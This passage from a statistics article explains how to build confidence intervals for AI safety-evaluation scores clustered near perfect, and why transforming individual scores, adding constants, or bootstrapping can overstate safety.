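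With no explanatory variables, this model gives almost exactly the logit-t interval. The estimate p solves Σ(sᵢ − p) = 0, where sᵢ are the scores, so p is the sample mean. The standard error of its logit is √Σ(sᵢ − p)² / (n · p(1 − p)), which differs from the logit-t formula only because it divides the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval for Dataset B is 0.883 to 0.986. The model can't improve the interval for a single overall mean, but it is useful when evaluators want to know how the average score changes with, say, the language of the prompt or the kind of harm.

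### How far the results extend to safety scores

Arawjo's average depends on the 14 distributions it covers. Five are symmetric, and only two have a mean of 0.9 or more. One of these two, Beta(6, 0.35), has a mean of 0.945 and a skewness of −2.5. The other, with 70% perfect scores, has a mean of 0.90 and a skewness of −1.8. Both are much less skewed than Dataset B, which has a skewness of −4.8, and neither includes many serious failures. About 0.3% of scores in the first are below 0.5, and about one in 7,000 scores in the second is below 0.1.

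The exact calculation for Dataset B's proportions gives 88% coverage, which is below the worst case that Arawjo found for logit-t. The table compares four methods on samples of 50 from that population. The normal-inverse-gamma row uses the prior described above, and the last row puts the sum of the scores into the Wilson formula.

| Method | Interval for Dataset B | Wholly above true mean | Wholly below | Coverage |
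|---|---|---|---|---|
| t interval | 0.912 to 1.004 | 17% | almost never | 83% |
| Logit-t | 0.879 to 0.986 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 88% |
| Normal-inverse-gamma | 0.902 to 0.996 | 5.0% | 0.8% | 94% |
| Wilson on the sum | 0.863 to 0.988 | 0% | 1.9% | 98% |

The Wilson interval does well here because it doesn't use the sample's spread, so a lucky sample can't make it too narrow. Even with 50 perfect scores, its lower end is only 0.929. The extra width may be acceptable for a claim of minimum safety, especially when most imperfect scores are serious failures and the true spread is close to binomial.

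Continuous scores from a language model judge can be harder still. Suppose a judge spreads 98% of its scores evenly between 0.97 and 1 and gives the other 2% a score of 0. The true mean is 0.965. A sample of 50 contains no zeros 36% of the time, and its logit-t interval is then only about half a percentage point wide and centred near 0.985, so it misses the true mean. Coverage therefore can't exceed 64%. If the judge had given every safe response exactly 1, the intervals from these samples would have had zero width, and the Clopper-Pearson fallback would have replaced them with wider ones. Meaningless variation among the safe responses' scores keeps the fallback from applying. None of the 14 distributions combines a tight cluster near 1 with rare scores near 0.

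Arawjo also sampled from real benchmarks, treating the average over each full benchmark as the true mean, but these samples don't fill this gap. Only five of the model-benchmark pairs have continuous scores. Two measure how closely news summaries match a reference text, one measures the same for answers to trick questions, and one measures whether a model follows formatting instructions. The fifth, Do-Not-Answer, is a safety test of questions that a model should decline, with harmfulness scores rescaled from 0 to 6. Arawjo included no real rubric data because few large benchmarks that use rubrics turned up.

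On these five pairs, coverage averaged 96.1% for the logit-t interval and 94.8% for the t interval, so the choice between them made little difference. With 100 items, the t interval's coverage rose to 96.6%, above the nominal level, probably because 100 items were a sizeable share of some benchmarks. When a sample includes much of a benchmark, its average is closer to the full average than the formula assumes.

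Evaluators who use the package should also record its version. The page for *evalstats* 0.2.0, an earlier release, describes 99% bootstrap intervals, with a smoothed bootstrap as the default for comparing non-binary scores. Two evaluations that cite the package may therefore use different kinds of interval.

### When a language model assigns the scores

A logit-t interval around a judge's average score is an interval for what the judge would say on average, including its mistakes. To estimate what people would say, evalstats uses prediction-powered inference, a method that combines many judge scores with a small random sample of human ones. The corrected mean is

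H + λ(J_unlabelled − J_labelled),

where H is the average human score on the labelled responses, and the two J terms are the judge's average scores on the unlabelled and labelled ones. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is larger when the judge tracks the human scores closely. In Arawjo's simulations, logit-t intervals with this correction had coverage near or above the nominal level. The package requires at least 15 human labels and the study recommends 30 or more.

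Near the maximum, the human-labelled sample can show no disagreement between the judge and the humans, just as a set of perfect scores shows no variation. If they disagree on 2% of responses overall, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no disagreement, and the correction then treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled responses on which the judge is wrong by the smallest possible step, once in each direction. That step is a complete error for pass/fail scores, but it may be only 0.01 for continuous scores, which is far too small to represent the error of a judge that gives a dangerous response full marks.

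## What happens when each score is transformed before averaging?

The method used so far transforms only the average score. Many researchers learn instead to transform every score, build an ordinary interval for the mean of the transformed scores, and convert its endpoints back to the original scale. *Transformations, means, and confidence intervals*, a statistics note in the medical journal BMJ, recommends this approach for logarithms, reciprocals and square roots.

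This score-level transformation estimates

g⁻¹(average of g(s)),

where s is a single score and the average runs over the whole population. Unless g is linear, this is generally different from the mean score. Converting the ends back preserves coverage, so the interval may be perfectly good for this other quantity and still miss the mean.

The arcsine square root turns Dataset B's scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 into 1.571, 1.107, 0.785 and 0. The mean of all the transformed scores is 1.496, with a standard error of 0.0375, so the t interval runs from 1.420 to just above π/2, the maximum of the transformed scale. On the original scale, the centre is 0.994 and the interval is 0.978 to 1. The sample mean, 0.958, is below the whole interval. A reader would conclude that the model falls 0.6% short of perfect safety, when the average shortfall in the sample is 4.2%.

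In a population with Dataset B's proportions, an interval built this way from 50 scores contains the true mean only about 16% of the time. This figure is calculated from the exact probabilities of all possible samples. When the interval misses, it almost always lies above the true mean and so overstates safety. Using more prompts makes coverage worse, because the interval narrows around 0.994, which is higher than the true mean.

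### Which way the error goes

For an increasing g, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference between the back-transformed centre and the mean score. If the slope of g increases throughout, the average of g(s) is at least as large as g of the average score, so the back-transformed centre is at or above the mean. If the slope decreases throughout, as it does for the logarithm and the square root, the centre is at or below the mean.

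Suppose each score s is transformed with the arcsine square root, g(s). If the population mean μ is above about 0.845, back-transforming the population average of g(s) never gives a value below μ. Jensen's inequality doesn't show this directly, because the slope of g falls up to a score of 0.5 and rises after that, but a tangent line does. The tangent to g at μ lies on or below the curve for every score from 0 to 1, and averaging both over the population shows that the average of g(s) is at least g(μ).

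The overstatement is extreme for pass/fail scores. If a model fails a share q of prompts, the back-transformed failure rate is sin²(πq/2), or about 2.5q² when q is small. Dataset A's failure rate of 2% becomes 0.1%.

Averaging the scores before transforming causes a much smaller bias. Hirose and colleagues show that back-transforming the average of a transformed estimate gives a value that differs from the true mean by about half the estimate's variance times g''/g'. This bias is about 0.003 for the arcsine in Dataset B, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The gap of 0.036 from transforming each score first doesn't shrink, because it depends on the variation among individual scores.

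The BMJ note presents it as an advantage that transforming data reduces the influence of extreme observations. In its example, the interval is wider for the ordinary mean than for the geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms. In a safety test, the extreme observations are the dangerous responses, so reducing their influence defeats the purpose of the test.

### Perfect scores and the added constant

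The logit of a perfect score is infinite, so evaluators who want to transform every score have to alter the data or the formula. In *The arcsine is asinine*, a paper on proportions in ecology, Warton and Hui (2011) suggest log((s + ε)/(1 − s + ε)), where ε is a small constant. When proportions are large, they set ε to the smallest non-zero value of 1 − s, which is 0.2 in Dataset B. They also encourage users to try other values.

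The table shows the results for three constants, after inverting the altered formula exactly.

| ε | Back-transformed centre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.971 | 0.937 to 1.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.994 | 0.985 to 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

The apparent shortfall drops from 2.9% to 0.1%, although the responses are the same. As ε approaches zero, the centre approaches 1, because the 45 perfect scores outweigh the single zero. Even the altered logit can give an interval that extends above 1, because its scale ends at a finite value, log((1 + ε)/ε).

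The logarithm of the shortfall, 1 − s, is also undefined for a perfect score, whose shortfall is zero. A common workaround is to add 1 before taking the logarithm, but the result then depends on the units. Dataset B's back-transformed shortfall is 3.3% if shortfalls are measured as fractions and 0.42% if they are measured in percentage points.

*Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for economists estimating a treatment's effect on an outcome that is sometimes zero. If the function applied to the outcome behaves like a logarithm for large values but is defined at zero, multiplying the outcome by *a* changes the estimated effect by approximately log(*a*) times the treatment's effect on the share of non-zero outcomes. For two models whose shares of imperfect responses differ by five percentage points, using units 100 times smaller could shift the difference in mean logs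 by about 0.23.

### Recovering the mean

When the transformed scores are symmetric, the back-transformed centre is the median score, because the mean of the transformed scores equals their median and back-transforming with an increasing function preserves the median. Dataset B's arcsine-transformed scores aren't symmetric, and its back-transformed centre of 0.994 is neither the median nor the mean score.

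In the best-known symmetric case, the log-normal distribution, the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the original quantity has median e^μ and mean e^(μ + σ²/2). Back-transforming an interval for μ therefore gives an interval for the median.

Olsson (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Log-Normal Distribution*, shows that the back-transformed interval is unreliable as a confidence interval for the mean. For a sample of 40 observations from a population with a mean of 244.7, the interval was 122 to 232, which contains neither the population mean nor the sample mean of 275. In his simulations, the interval's coverage of the population mean fell from 86.2% with five observations to 45.2% with 20, 5.7% with 50 and zero with 200.

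The statistician David Cox proposed building an interval for μ + σ²/2 instead:

ȳ + s²/2 ± z√(s²/n + s⁴/(2(n − 1))),

where ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. The second term under the square root allows for the uncertainty in s². Olsson replaces z with a t multiplier, which gives 188 to 415 in his example. Coverage of this version stayed between 93.5% and 95.7% for samples of 5 to 1,000.

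Charles Land derived an exact interval in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Functions of the Normal Mean and Variance*, but it requires special tables. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew (2003), in *Inferences on the means of lognormal distributions using generalized p-values*, replace the tables with a short simulation. They repeatedly draw plausible values of μ and σ² given the data, calculate μ + σ²/2 each time, and take percentiles of the results. The coverage of their upper limits matched the nominal level in every case they tried, even with three observations.

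They also explain why people who study workplace exposure to contaminants need the mean, even though the median is easier to handle. Exposure limits apply to the mean, and the median has no physiological meaning without information about the spread. Safety scores are similar, since the expected total harm over many responses depends on the mean.

These methods don't transfer well to safety scores. A perfect score has a shortfall of zero, which has no logarithm, so a log-normal model could describe only the imperfect scores. Dataset B has five of these, with a mean shortfall of 0.42. Olsson's version of the Cox interval for that mean runs from 0.15 to 1.24, although no shortfall can exceed 1. *Confidence Interval Estimation for Means After Data Transformations to Normality* (1974) extends Land's approach to other transformations. The extension still requires the transformed data to be normally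 distributed, and no increasing transformation can make data with 45 identical scores look normal.

Duan's smearing estimator doesn't require normality. Duan (1983) designed it for regressions on a transformed scale, such as a model of medical spending. To predict the mean outcome for one set of inputs, the method adds every residual in the dataset to the fitted value, back-transforms each sum and averages the results. In *retransformation*, a post on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, Nick Cox (2002) points out that the method works for any smooth increasing or decreasing transformation.

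With a single set of scores and no explanatory variables, the fitted value is the mean of g(s). Adding each residual to it gives back each g(s). Smearing then back-transforms these values and averages them, so the estimate of one overall safety score is the ordinary average of the untransformed scores. The smearing estimator is more useful in regressions, but it gives only a point estimate, so a confidence interval requires a separate method.

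The Box-Cox transformation, (y^λ − 1)/λ, lets the data choose the power λ, with the logarithm as the case λ = 0. If the transformed data are normal with mean μ and variance σ², back-transforming μ gives the median, (1 + λμ)^(1/λ). Multiplying this by

1 + σ²(1 − λ)/(2(1 + λμ)²)

approximately recovers the mean when σ² is small. Without such a correction, the interval can lose nearly all its coverage of the mean, as Olsson's results show for λ = 0.

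Estimating the power λ adds another source of error. In simulations with 120 observations and a true power of 1, *Quantile-Quantile Methodology* (Hawkins, 2023) found that the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.28, so data that need no transformation could easily appear to need a square root. An interval that treats the estimated power as known leaves out this uncertainty and will tend to be too narrow.

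### Intervals for a median or a low quantile

Evaluators who want the median can get an interval without transforming the scores. If the distribution is continuous, each score has a 50% chance of being below the true median, so the number of scores below it follows a binomial distribution. With 50 scores, this number has a 96.7% chance of being between 18 and 32, so the interval from the 18th to the 33rd lowest score has 96.7% coverage. Coverage is at least as high when scores are tied.

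*One-sample aggregate data meta-analysis of medians* (McGrath, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) uses a normal approximation to this interval for the medians of separate studies, with ends at the sample quantiles ½ ± 1.96/(2√n). An increasing transformation doesn't change the order of the scores, so transforming them, finding the interval and converting it back gives the same two scores as finding it directly.

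Only five scores in Dataset B are below 1, so the confidence interval for the median is 1 to 1, which is correct but useless for judging safety.

The share of responses at or below a threshold is more informative. In Dataset B, two of the 50 scores are 0.5 or lower. The Wilson interval for the true share is 1.1% to 13.5%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.5% to 13.7%. An increasing transformation moves the threshold along with the scores, so it doesn't affect the count. Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick one that makes the model look better.

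Evaluators can make a similar claim about a low quantile of the scores. If the 10th percentile of the population were below 0.5, at least 10% of responses would score below 0.5, and a sample of 50 would contain at most one such score no more than 3.4% of the time. Dataset B contains exactly one, so evaluators can say with at least 95% confidence that at least 90% of responses score 0.5 or higher.

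Lower quantiles require more data. With 50 scores, even the lowest cannot serve as a 95% lower confidence limit for the 5th percentile, because all 50 are above that percentile in 7.7% of samples. A 95% limit requires at least 59 prompts.

### Averaging categories on a transformed scale

The same error can occur when evaluators combine results from several categories of harm. Suppose a test has ten categories with 100 prompts each, and a model responds safely to 99% of the prompts in nine categories but only 70% in the tenth.

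| How the evaluators combine the categories | Overall safe-response rate |
|---|---|
| Average the rates | 0.961 |
| Average the arcsines and convert back | 0.978 |
| Average the logits and convert back | 0.986 |
| Average the logits, weighted by inverse variance | 0.877 |

Averaging with equal weights on the arcsine or logit scale partly hides the weak category. Inverse-variance weighting, common in meta-analysis (the statistical combination of separate studies), gives more weight to more precise estimates. On the logit scale, it gives the category with 30 failures 21 times the weight of a category with one failure, so the weak category dominates the result.

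To get an interval for the plain average, evaluators can average the category rates with weights chosen in advance, calculate its standard error, and only then transform the average. In this example, the standard error is 0.0055 and the logit interval is 0.949 to 0.970.

### The Freeman-Tukey dispute

Medical researchers have a long-running dispute about a more complicated transformation for combining proportions. In 1950, Murray Freeman and John Tukey proposed the double arcsine,

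θ = ½[arcsin√(a/(N + 1)) + arcsin√((a + 1)/(N + 1))],

for a events in N trials. Its variance is close to 1/(4N + 2), and it is more stable than the plain arcsine when events are rare. Converting θ back to a proportion requires a value of N. A single study supplies one, but a combined result has no sample size of its own. In 1978, J. J. Miller suggested the harmonic mean of the studies' sample sizes, which is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal.

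*Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, ranging from 29 to more than 200,000 people. The combined infection rate was zero, with a confidence interval from zero to zero, even though the studies had found infections. Three other methods that assumed a single common rate gave about 1.95 infections per 1,000 people.

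The harmonic mean of the sample sizes was 85, and with 85 trials even zero events give a θ of 0.054. The combined θ was 0.044, lower than any proportion can produce at that sample size, so the software returned zero. The double arcsine treats events and non-events symmetrically, so a combined safety score could likewise be 100%, with an interval from 100% to 100%, despite recorded failures.

Doi and Xu (2021), in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions*, replied that the critics had overlooked a better method, from 2013, for converting the result back. It replaces the harmonic mean with the inverse of the combined variance, which acts as an effective sample size. In Schwarzer and colleagues' own figures, raising the assumed sample size from 500 to 10,000 changes the result from 1.08 to 1.90 infections per 1,000.

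Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, argue that no choice of N can fix the method, because the transform has already put studies of different sizes on different scales. One of the Nepal studies found 32 infections among 16,557 people, and another found one among 676. The larger study had the higher rate (0.193% versus 0.148%) but the lower θ (0.0443 versus 0.0464). Combining the two with the inverse-variance method gives 0.194%, which is higher than either study's rate. With Miller's harmonic mean, four studies that all find a rate of exactly 10% can produce an interval that excludes 10%.

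In *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis*, Abdulmajeed, Chivese and Doi (2025) respond that these reversals are too small to matter in practice. In 200 simulated meta-analyses with true rates above 99.8%, double-arcsine intervals covered the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 87.5% for logit intervals. On the Nepal data, the inverse-variance method gives a sensible 1.91 infections per 1,000.

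This evidence supports the double arcsine over the logit when events are rare, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The simulations don't include the plain arcsine, which Röver and Friede recommend and which can be converted back without a sample size. The ten studies in each simulated meta-analysis also shared one true rate, whereas categories of harm usually have different true rates. Averaging different rates on any nonlinear scale changes the quantity being estimated, whichever formula converts the result back.

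In *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, Lin and Xu (2020) accept these transformations within a single study but advise against using them to combine studies. Like Schwarzer and colleagues, they favour generalised linear mixed models, which treat the counts as binomial and usually assume that the studies' true logits follow a normal distribution. These models need no added constant when a score is perfect, but they may fail to converge with fewer than about ten studies or events. Converting the average logit back to a proportion gives the median study's rate, so an evaluator who wants the mean rate must still average over the fitted distribution.

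The documentation for metafor, a widely used meta-analysis package, strongly advises against the double arcsine, but *Occurrence and Severity of Mental Health Disorders Among Patients*, a 2026 review of studies of people with cancer, still uses it to combine proportions. The review converts the results back with the plain squared sine, which doesn't require choosing a sample size.

### The case against the arcsine

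Warton and Hui argue that better methods have made even the plain arcsine transformation obsolete. They found that 20 of 51 ecology papers that analysed proportions had used it. It stabilises the variance only approximately, and only when every proportion comes from the same number of trials. They see no reason to prefer it for graded proportions, which have no binomial variance to stabilise.

A regression on the arcsine scale can also give nonsensical predictions, because the squared sine used to back-transform them rises and falls. In data on leaf area loss, the fitted slope implied that slower-growing leaves lose more, but the model predicted the same 0.42% loss for leaves that expand in 5.35 days and leaves that take 19 days.

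For pass/fail data, Warton and Hui recommend logistic regression, with an extra random term if the results vary more than a binomial distribution allows. In their simulations, this approach usually detected real differences more often than the arcsine transformation did, but its false-positive rate in the smallest samples was up to 11% instead of 5%.

*Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, the documentation for a statistics package that uses the arcsine, correctly replies that the logit doesn't stabilise the variance. It also criticises Warton and Hui for analysing groups of three participants, but this misreads their design. Their smallest groups had three proportions, each based on 12 trials.

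Most of this argument concerns comparisons between groups, so it doesn't establish which transformation suits the interval for a single mean. For that interval, whether the scores are transformed before or after averaging matters more than the choice between arcsine and logit. Warton and Hui's proposal for graded data, which takes the logit of every score with an added constant, changes the quantity being estimated, just as the arcsine does. Logistic regression without a random term avoids this problem because it applies the logit to the expected score rather than to each score.

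## Can skewness corrections or the bootstrap replace a chosen transformation?

The logit and arcsine transformations make the interval asymmetric by an amount that depends only on the mean. Evaluators can instead estimate the skewness from the scores and correct for it, or use the bootstrap, which resamples the scores and builds the interval from the resamples. Both methods still give an interval for the mean, but they depend heavily on which low scores happen to be in the sample.

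### Johnson's and Hall's corrections

The Edgeworth expansion gives the effect of skewness on the t statistic, T. With κ = γ/(6√n), where γ is the skewness, it adds κ(2x² + 1)φ(x) to the normal probability. In 1978, Norman Johnson proposed a modified statistic that cancels this term:

T_J = T + κ(2T² + 1)

Johnson's method adds the same T² term that the ideal transformation would. Evaluators calculate κ from the sample, so the data determine the amount of curvature.

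To turn a test statistic into an interval, evaluators collect every candidate mean for which the statistic lies between −2.01 and 2.01. With T_J, this fails for Dataset B, where κ is −0.113. As the candidate mean falls, T rises, but T_J peaks at 0.99 and then falls. Because T_J never reaches 2.01, this method can't reject a candidate for being too low. Boik notes that Johnson's statistic doesn't always increase with T and so can't produce an interval at every confidence level.

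Hesterberg gives a simpler interval that applies the correction directly to the ends:

mean + (s/√n) × (κ(1 + 2t²) ± t),

where t is the usual multiplier. For Dataset B, this skewness-adjusted t interval is 0.889 to 0.981, compared with 0.912 to 1.004 for the t interval. It also misbehaves when the skewness is large. The 99% interval for Dataset B ends at 0.9796, slightly below the end of the 95% interval, 0.9805. Hesterberg recommends holding the curve flat beyond its turning point in such cases.

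In 1992, Peter Hall added a cubic term to Johnson's statistic so that it never turns back:

T_H = T + 2κT² + (4/3)κ²T³ + κ

The first three terms equal ((1 + 2κT)³ − 1)/(6κ), and a cube always increases, so each value of T_H corresponds to exactly one value of T. The interval takes three steps:

1. Set y to 2.01 and then to −2.01.
2. For each y, calculate T = ((1 + 6κ(y − κ))^(1/3) − 1)/(2κ), using the real cube root, which is negative for a negative number.
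3. Subtract each T times the standard error from the mean.

For Dataset B, the two values of T are 7.79 and −1.40. With a standard error of 0.0229, the interval is 0.780 to 0.990.

The lower end is so far away because the cubic curve is almost flat around T = 4.4, where T_H is only 1.36. T has to rise a long way before T_H reaches 2.01, so small changes in the scores can move the lower end a lot. A sample with 47 perfect scores and three of 0.8 has a lower end of 0.931. If one of the perfect scores drops to 0.8, the lower end rises to 0.955, even though the responses are worse.

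### Percentile intervals

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron invented, replaces these formulas with simulation. Evaluators can't draw thousands of new samples from the population to see how much the mean varies, so they draw them from the original sample instead.

To bootstrap Dataset B, a computer draws 50 scores at random from the original 50, returning each score before the next draw, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. A resample may contain two zeros, and about 36% of resamples contain none. The computer records the mean of each resample and repeats the process, typically 10,000 times. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and about 15,000 to estimate the tails to within a tenth of their intended size. More resamples reduce the noise in the simulation but add no information about the population, and the resampled means stay centred on 0.958.

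For Dataset B, the percentile interval (the middle 95% of the resampled means) is 0.908 to 0.992.

An increasing transformation doesn't change the order of the resampled means, so the percentile interval is the same on every such scale, but the t interval depends on the scale. Hesterberg compares the risk of heart disease in people with high and low blood pressure, where the ratio of the two risks was about 2.1. The percentile interval for the ratio was 1.31 to 3.70 whether he worked with the ratio or its logarithm. The t interval was 0.89 to 3.31 when computed from the ratio, and about 1.25 to 3.51 when computed from the logarithm and converted back. Only the first t interval contains 1, which would mean no difference in risk, so an analyst using t intervals could choose the scale that gave the preferred answer.

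Applying a logit before taking percentiles therefore has no effect on the percentile interval, but it does change the basic bootstrap interval, which reflects the percentile interval around the sample mean. For Dataset B, the basic interval is 0.924 to 1.008 when computed on the original scale and 0.808 to 0.981 when computed on the logit scale and back-transformed. On the original scale, the reflection makes the interval extend further above the mean than below it, when it should do the opposite.

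The percentile interval adjusts for skewness in the right direction, but not by enough. In large samples, skewness shifts both its ends by about 2.8κ standard errors, while a full correction at the 95% level shifts them by about 8.7κ.

### BCa and bootstrap-t intervals

Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same resampled means as the percentile bootstrap but takes different percentiles of them. It assumes that on some unknown scale the estimate is normally distributed, with a standard error that changes steadily with the true value. Evaluators don't have to find that scale, but they do have to estimate the bias correction and the acceleration.

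The first, z₀, measures how far off-centre the resampled means are. In Dataset B, 45.5% of them are below the sample mean (counting ties as half), which corresponds to a normal quantile of −0.11. The second, the acceleration constant a, measures how fast the standard error changes with the true value. For a mean, the usual estimate of a equals κ, which is −0.113 here. This means that, on the unknown scale, the standard error shrinks by about 11% each time the true value rises by one standard error.

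With z equal to −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper end, BCa replaces the usual percentile level with

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))).

For Dataset B, BCa uses the 0.24th and 92.2nd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, which gives an interval of 0.878 to 0.988. The logit-t interval is almost the same, 0.879 to 0.986. BCa also gives the same interval, after back-transformation, on every increasing scale, provided that evaluators use the same acceleration constant a.

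The bootstrap-t interval is based on each resample's t statistic instead of its mean. This statistic is the resample's mean minus the original mean, divided by the resample's own standard error. Its percentiles across resamples replace the multipliers from Student's t distribution. In Dataset B, the percentiles are −1.41 and 6.07, whereas the Student's t multipliers are −2.01 and 2.01. The larger percentile sets the lower end of the interval, which runs from 0.819 to 0.990.

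This lower end isn't stable. About 0.5% of resamples are all 1s, and another 1.7% have one 0.8 and 49 perfect scores, which gives a t value of 9.5. If these made up 2.5% of resamples instead of 2.2%, the lower end would move to 0.741. With 2,000 resamples, this happens by chance roughly one time in five. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) allows for such simulation error when it builds basic bootstrap intervals for a probability on a transformed scale. It replaces each estimated percentile with a cautious confidence limit for that percentile, which widens the interval.

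Bootstrap-t still benefits from a well-chosen transformation. It works best when the distribution of the t statistic doesn't depend on the true value, because the resamples come from a population whose mean is 0.958, not the unknown true mean. A variance-stabilising transformation helps by removing most of the link between the mean and its standard error. When a resample's only imperfect scores are one, two or three 0.8s, its standard error on the original scale is 0.0040, 0.0056 or 0.0068 respectively, but on the arcsine scale all three are between 0.031 and 0.032. With bootstrap-t on the arcsine scale, the lower end for Dataset B is 0.835, and the same simulation error would move it only to 0.800. Hesterberg describes a version of bootstrap-t that estimates the stabilising transformation by bootstrapping. Efron and Robert Tibshirani developed it because plain bootstrap-t worked poorly for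 correlation coefficients.

### What happens without the single zero

Bootstrap resamples contain only scores from the original sample, so if the sample missed serious failures, every resample will miss them too. The estimated skewness also depends on which failures the sample included. In Dataset B, the single zero contributes 89% of the sum of cubed differences from the mean, and the 0.5 contributes most of the rest.

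Suppose the evaluators had never drawn the prompt that produced the zero. The remaining 49 scores have a mean of 0.978 instead of 0.958. Their skewness is −4.3, close to the original −4.8, but the standard error falls from 0.0229 to 0.0121. The correction is therefore about the same size in standard errors but only about half as large on the score scale.

| Interval | Dataset B | Without the zero |
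|---|---|---|
| t | 0.912 to 1.004 | 0.953 to 1.002 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 0.889 to 0.981 | 0.942 to 0.991 |
| Hall | 0.780 to 0.990 | 0.879 to 0.995 |
| Percentile | 0.908 to 0.992 | 0.951 to 0.996 |
| BCa | 0.878 to 0.988 | 0.939 to 0.992 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.819 to 0.990 | 0.923 to 0.996 |
| Logit-t | 0.879 to 0.986 | 0.935 to 0.992 |

Removing one score raises the lower ends of the intervals by 0.04 to 0.10. This also happens with the logit-t interval, because it too takes its standard error from the sample. If all the scores are 1, none of these methods gives a useful interval.

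Bootstrap-t can also produce an interval with no lower limit when only a few scores are imperfect. A resample of all 1s has a standard error of zero and so an infinite t value. If more than 2.5% of resamples are like this, the interval has no lower limit. This happens whenever a sample contains one, two or three imperfect scores, however many prompts there are. In Dataset A, which has two failures, 13% of resamples are all 1s.

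*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) found infinite intervals of this kind for Poisson counts with mean 1, even with 19 observations. To avoid them, Owen gives every observation a random positive weight, drawn from a scaled beta distribution, instead of a whole number of copies that may be zero. This keeps the interval finite, but it is still a single point if all the scores are equal.

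### Coverage on skewed data

Hesterberg compared these methods on samples from an exponential distribution. For most sample sizes, he generated 10,000 samples and drew 10,000 resamples from each. He then found how many observations each method needs to meet his standard, which is that a 95% interval misses 2.25% to 2.75% of the time on each side.

| Interval | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap-t | 101 |
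| Skewness-adjusted t | 220 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| t | 4,815 |
| Basic bootstrap | more than 8,000 |

The two best methods, bootstrap-t and the skewness-adjusted t interval, correct for skewness fully to first order. They agree closely in large samples, although bootstrap-t takes thousands of resamples and the skewness-adjusted interval takes a one-line formula. For the 1,664 telephone repair times, the bootstrap-t interval extended 0.646 below the mean and 0.762 above it, and the skewness-adjusted interval extended 0.648 below and 0.765 above.

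Small samples give a different ranking. Owen drew 10,000 samples of ten observations from an exponential distribution and used 2,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. Coverage was 94.2% for the ordinary bootstrap-t, 93.1% for the version with beta weights, 90.0% for the t interval and 87.7% for BCa. Average interval lengths were 1.87 for the ordinary bootstrap-t, 1.52 for the beta version and 1.17 for BCa. Although BCa also corrects fully to first order, it undercovered in every setting Owen tried, and he rules it out for the mean of a small sample. His samples had at most 20 observations, so this conclusion may not hold for safety tests with hundreds of prompts.

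Neither study used scores that pile up at a maximum. For samples of 50 from a population with Dataset B's proportions, the exact probability that an interval lies wholly above the true mean, and so overstates safety, is 17% for the t interval, 14% for the percentile interval, and 10% for BCa, the skewness-adjusted t interval and the logit-t interval. The logit-t interval reaches 10% without estimating skewness. Large-sample theory would not have predicted BCa's 10%. A formula of Peter Hall's, which Owen reproduces, gives BCa 95.6% coverage for this population, but it assumes continuous data.

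Hall's cubic interval overstates safety in only 2.2% of these samples and bootstrap-t in 2.9%. Hall's method does this by setting very low lower limits, such as 0.780 for Dataset B, and bootstrap-t gives no lower limit in a quarter of the samples. These rates don't carry over to pass/fail tests. With 100 prompts and a true pass rate of 0.98, 13% of samples contain no failures, and Hall's formula can't produce an interval for them.

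### Bootstrapping on a transformed scale

Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, tested whether a transformation improves the basic bootstrap interval. They estimated a regression coefficient from yes/no outcomes for 30 units over 20, 30 or 40 periods. They simulated 1,000 datasets per scenario, with 399 resamples for each dataset. They compared the untransformed interval with intervals on a logarithmic scale, a Box-Cox scale and a Yeo-Johnson scale, which extends Box-Cox to negative values. For Box-Cox, they chose the power that made the resampled estimates least skewed.

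With 20 periods and explanatory variables unrelated to the model's hidden factors, the plain 95% interval covered the true coefficient 98.5% of the time. Using the Yeo-Johnson scale reduced coverage to 96.0% and shortened the interval by about 30%. When the variables were correlated with the hidden factors, the plain interval had 99.5% coverage, compared with 82.6% for Yeo-Johnson and 63.6% for the logarithm. The estimates were biased here and the bootstrap removed only part of the bias, so the resampled estimates didn't resemble the true sampling distribution. The transformations made the resampled estimates symmetric, which shortened the interval but didn't correct this mismatch.

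A sample mean is unbiased, so safety scores don't have that problem. But if a sample has no serious failures and the population has some, resamples won't resemble samples from the population. Choosing the power that removes skewness from those resamples would fit the transformation to the wrong distribution.

The percentile bootstrap interval can have good coverage near an upper limit. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) simulated an estimate close to its largest possible value, using 500 observations and 600 repetitions with 399 resamples each. Coverage was 94.8% for the percentile interval, 89.8% for the delta method and 73.4% for the basic interval, whose upper end could exceed the limit. But the bootstrap calculation failed 15.2% of the time, and the study presents the result as empirical evidence, not proof that the bootstrap is valid at a boundary.

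### Should evaluators bootstrap their scores?

People often recommend the bootstrap for awkward data because it doesn't require a formula or a named distribution. Hesterberg says the percentile interval should be used for large samples and classical methods for small ones, which is the reverse of common practice. On exponential data, the percentile interval was less accurate than the t interval for samples of up to 34. It is too narrow in small samples because the resamples vary slightly less than real samples would, and because it doesn't allow for error in the estimated spread. *An Optimal Transportation Approach for Improved Confidence Intervals* (2026) reports that its own method clearly beat bootstrap intervals for a mean, even with 50 observations.

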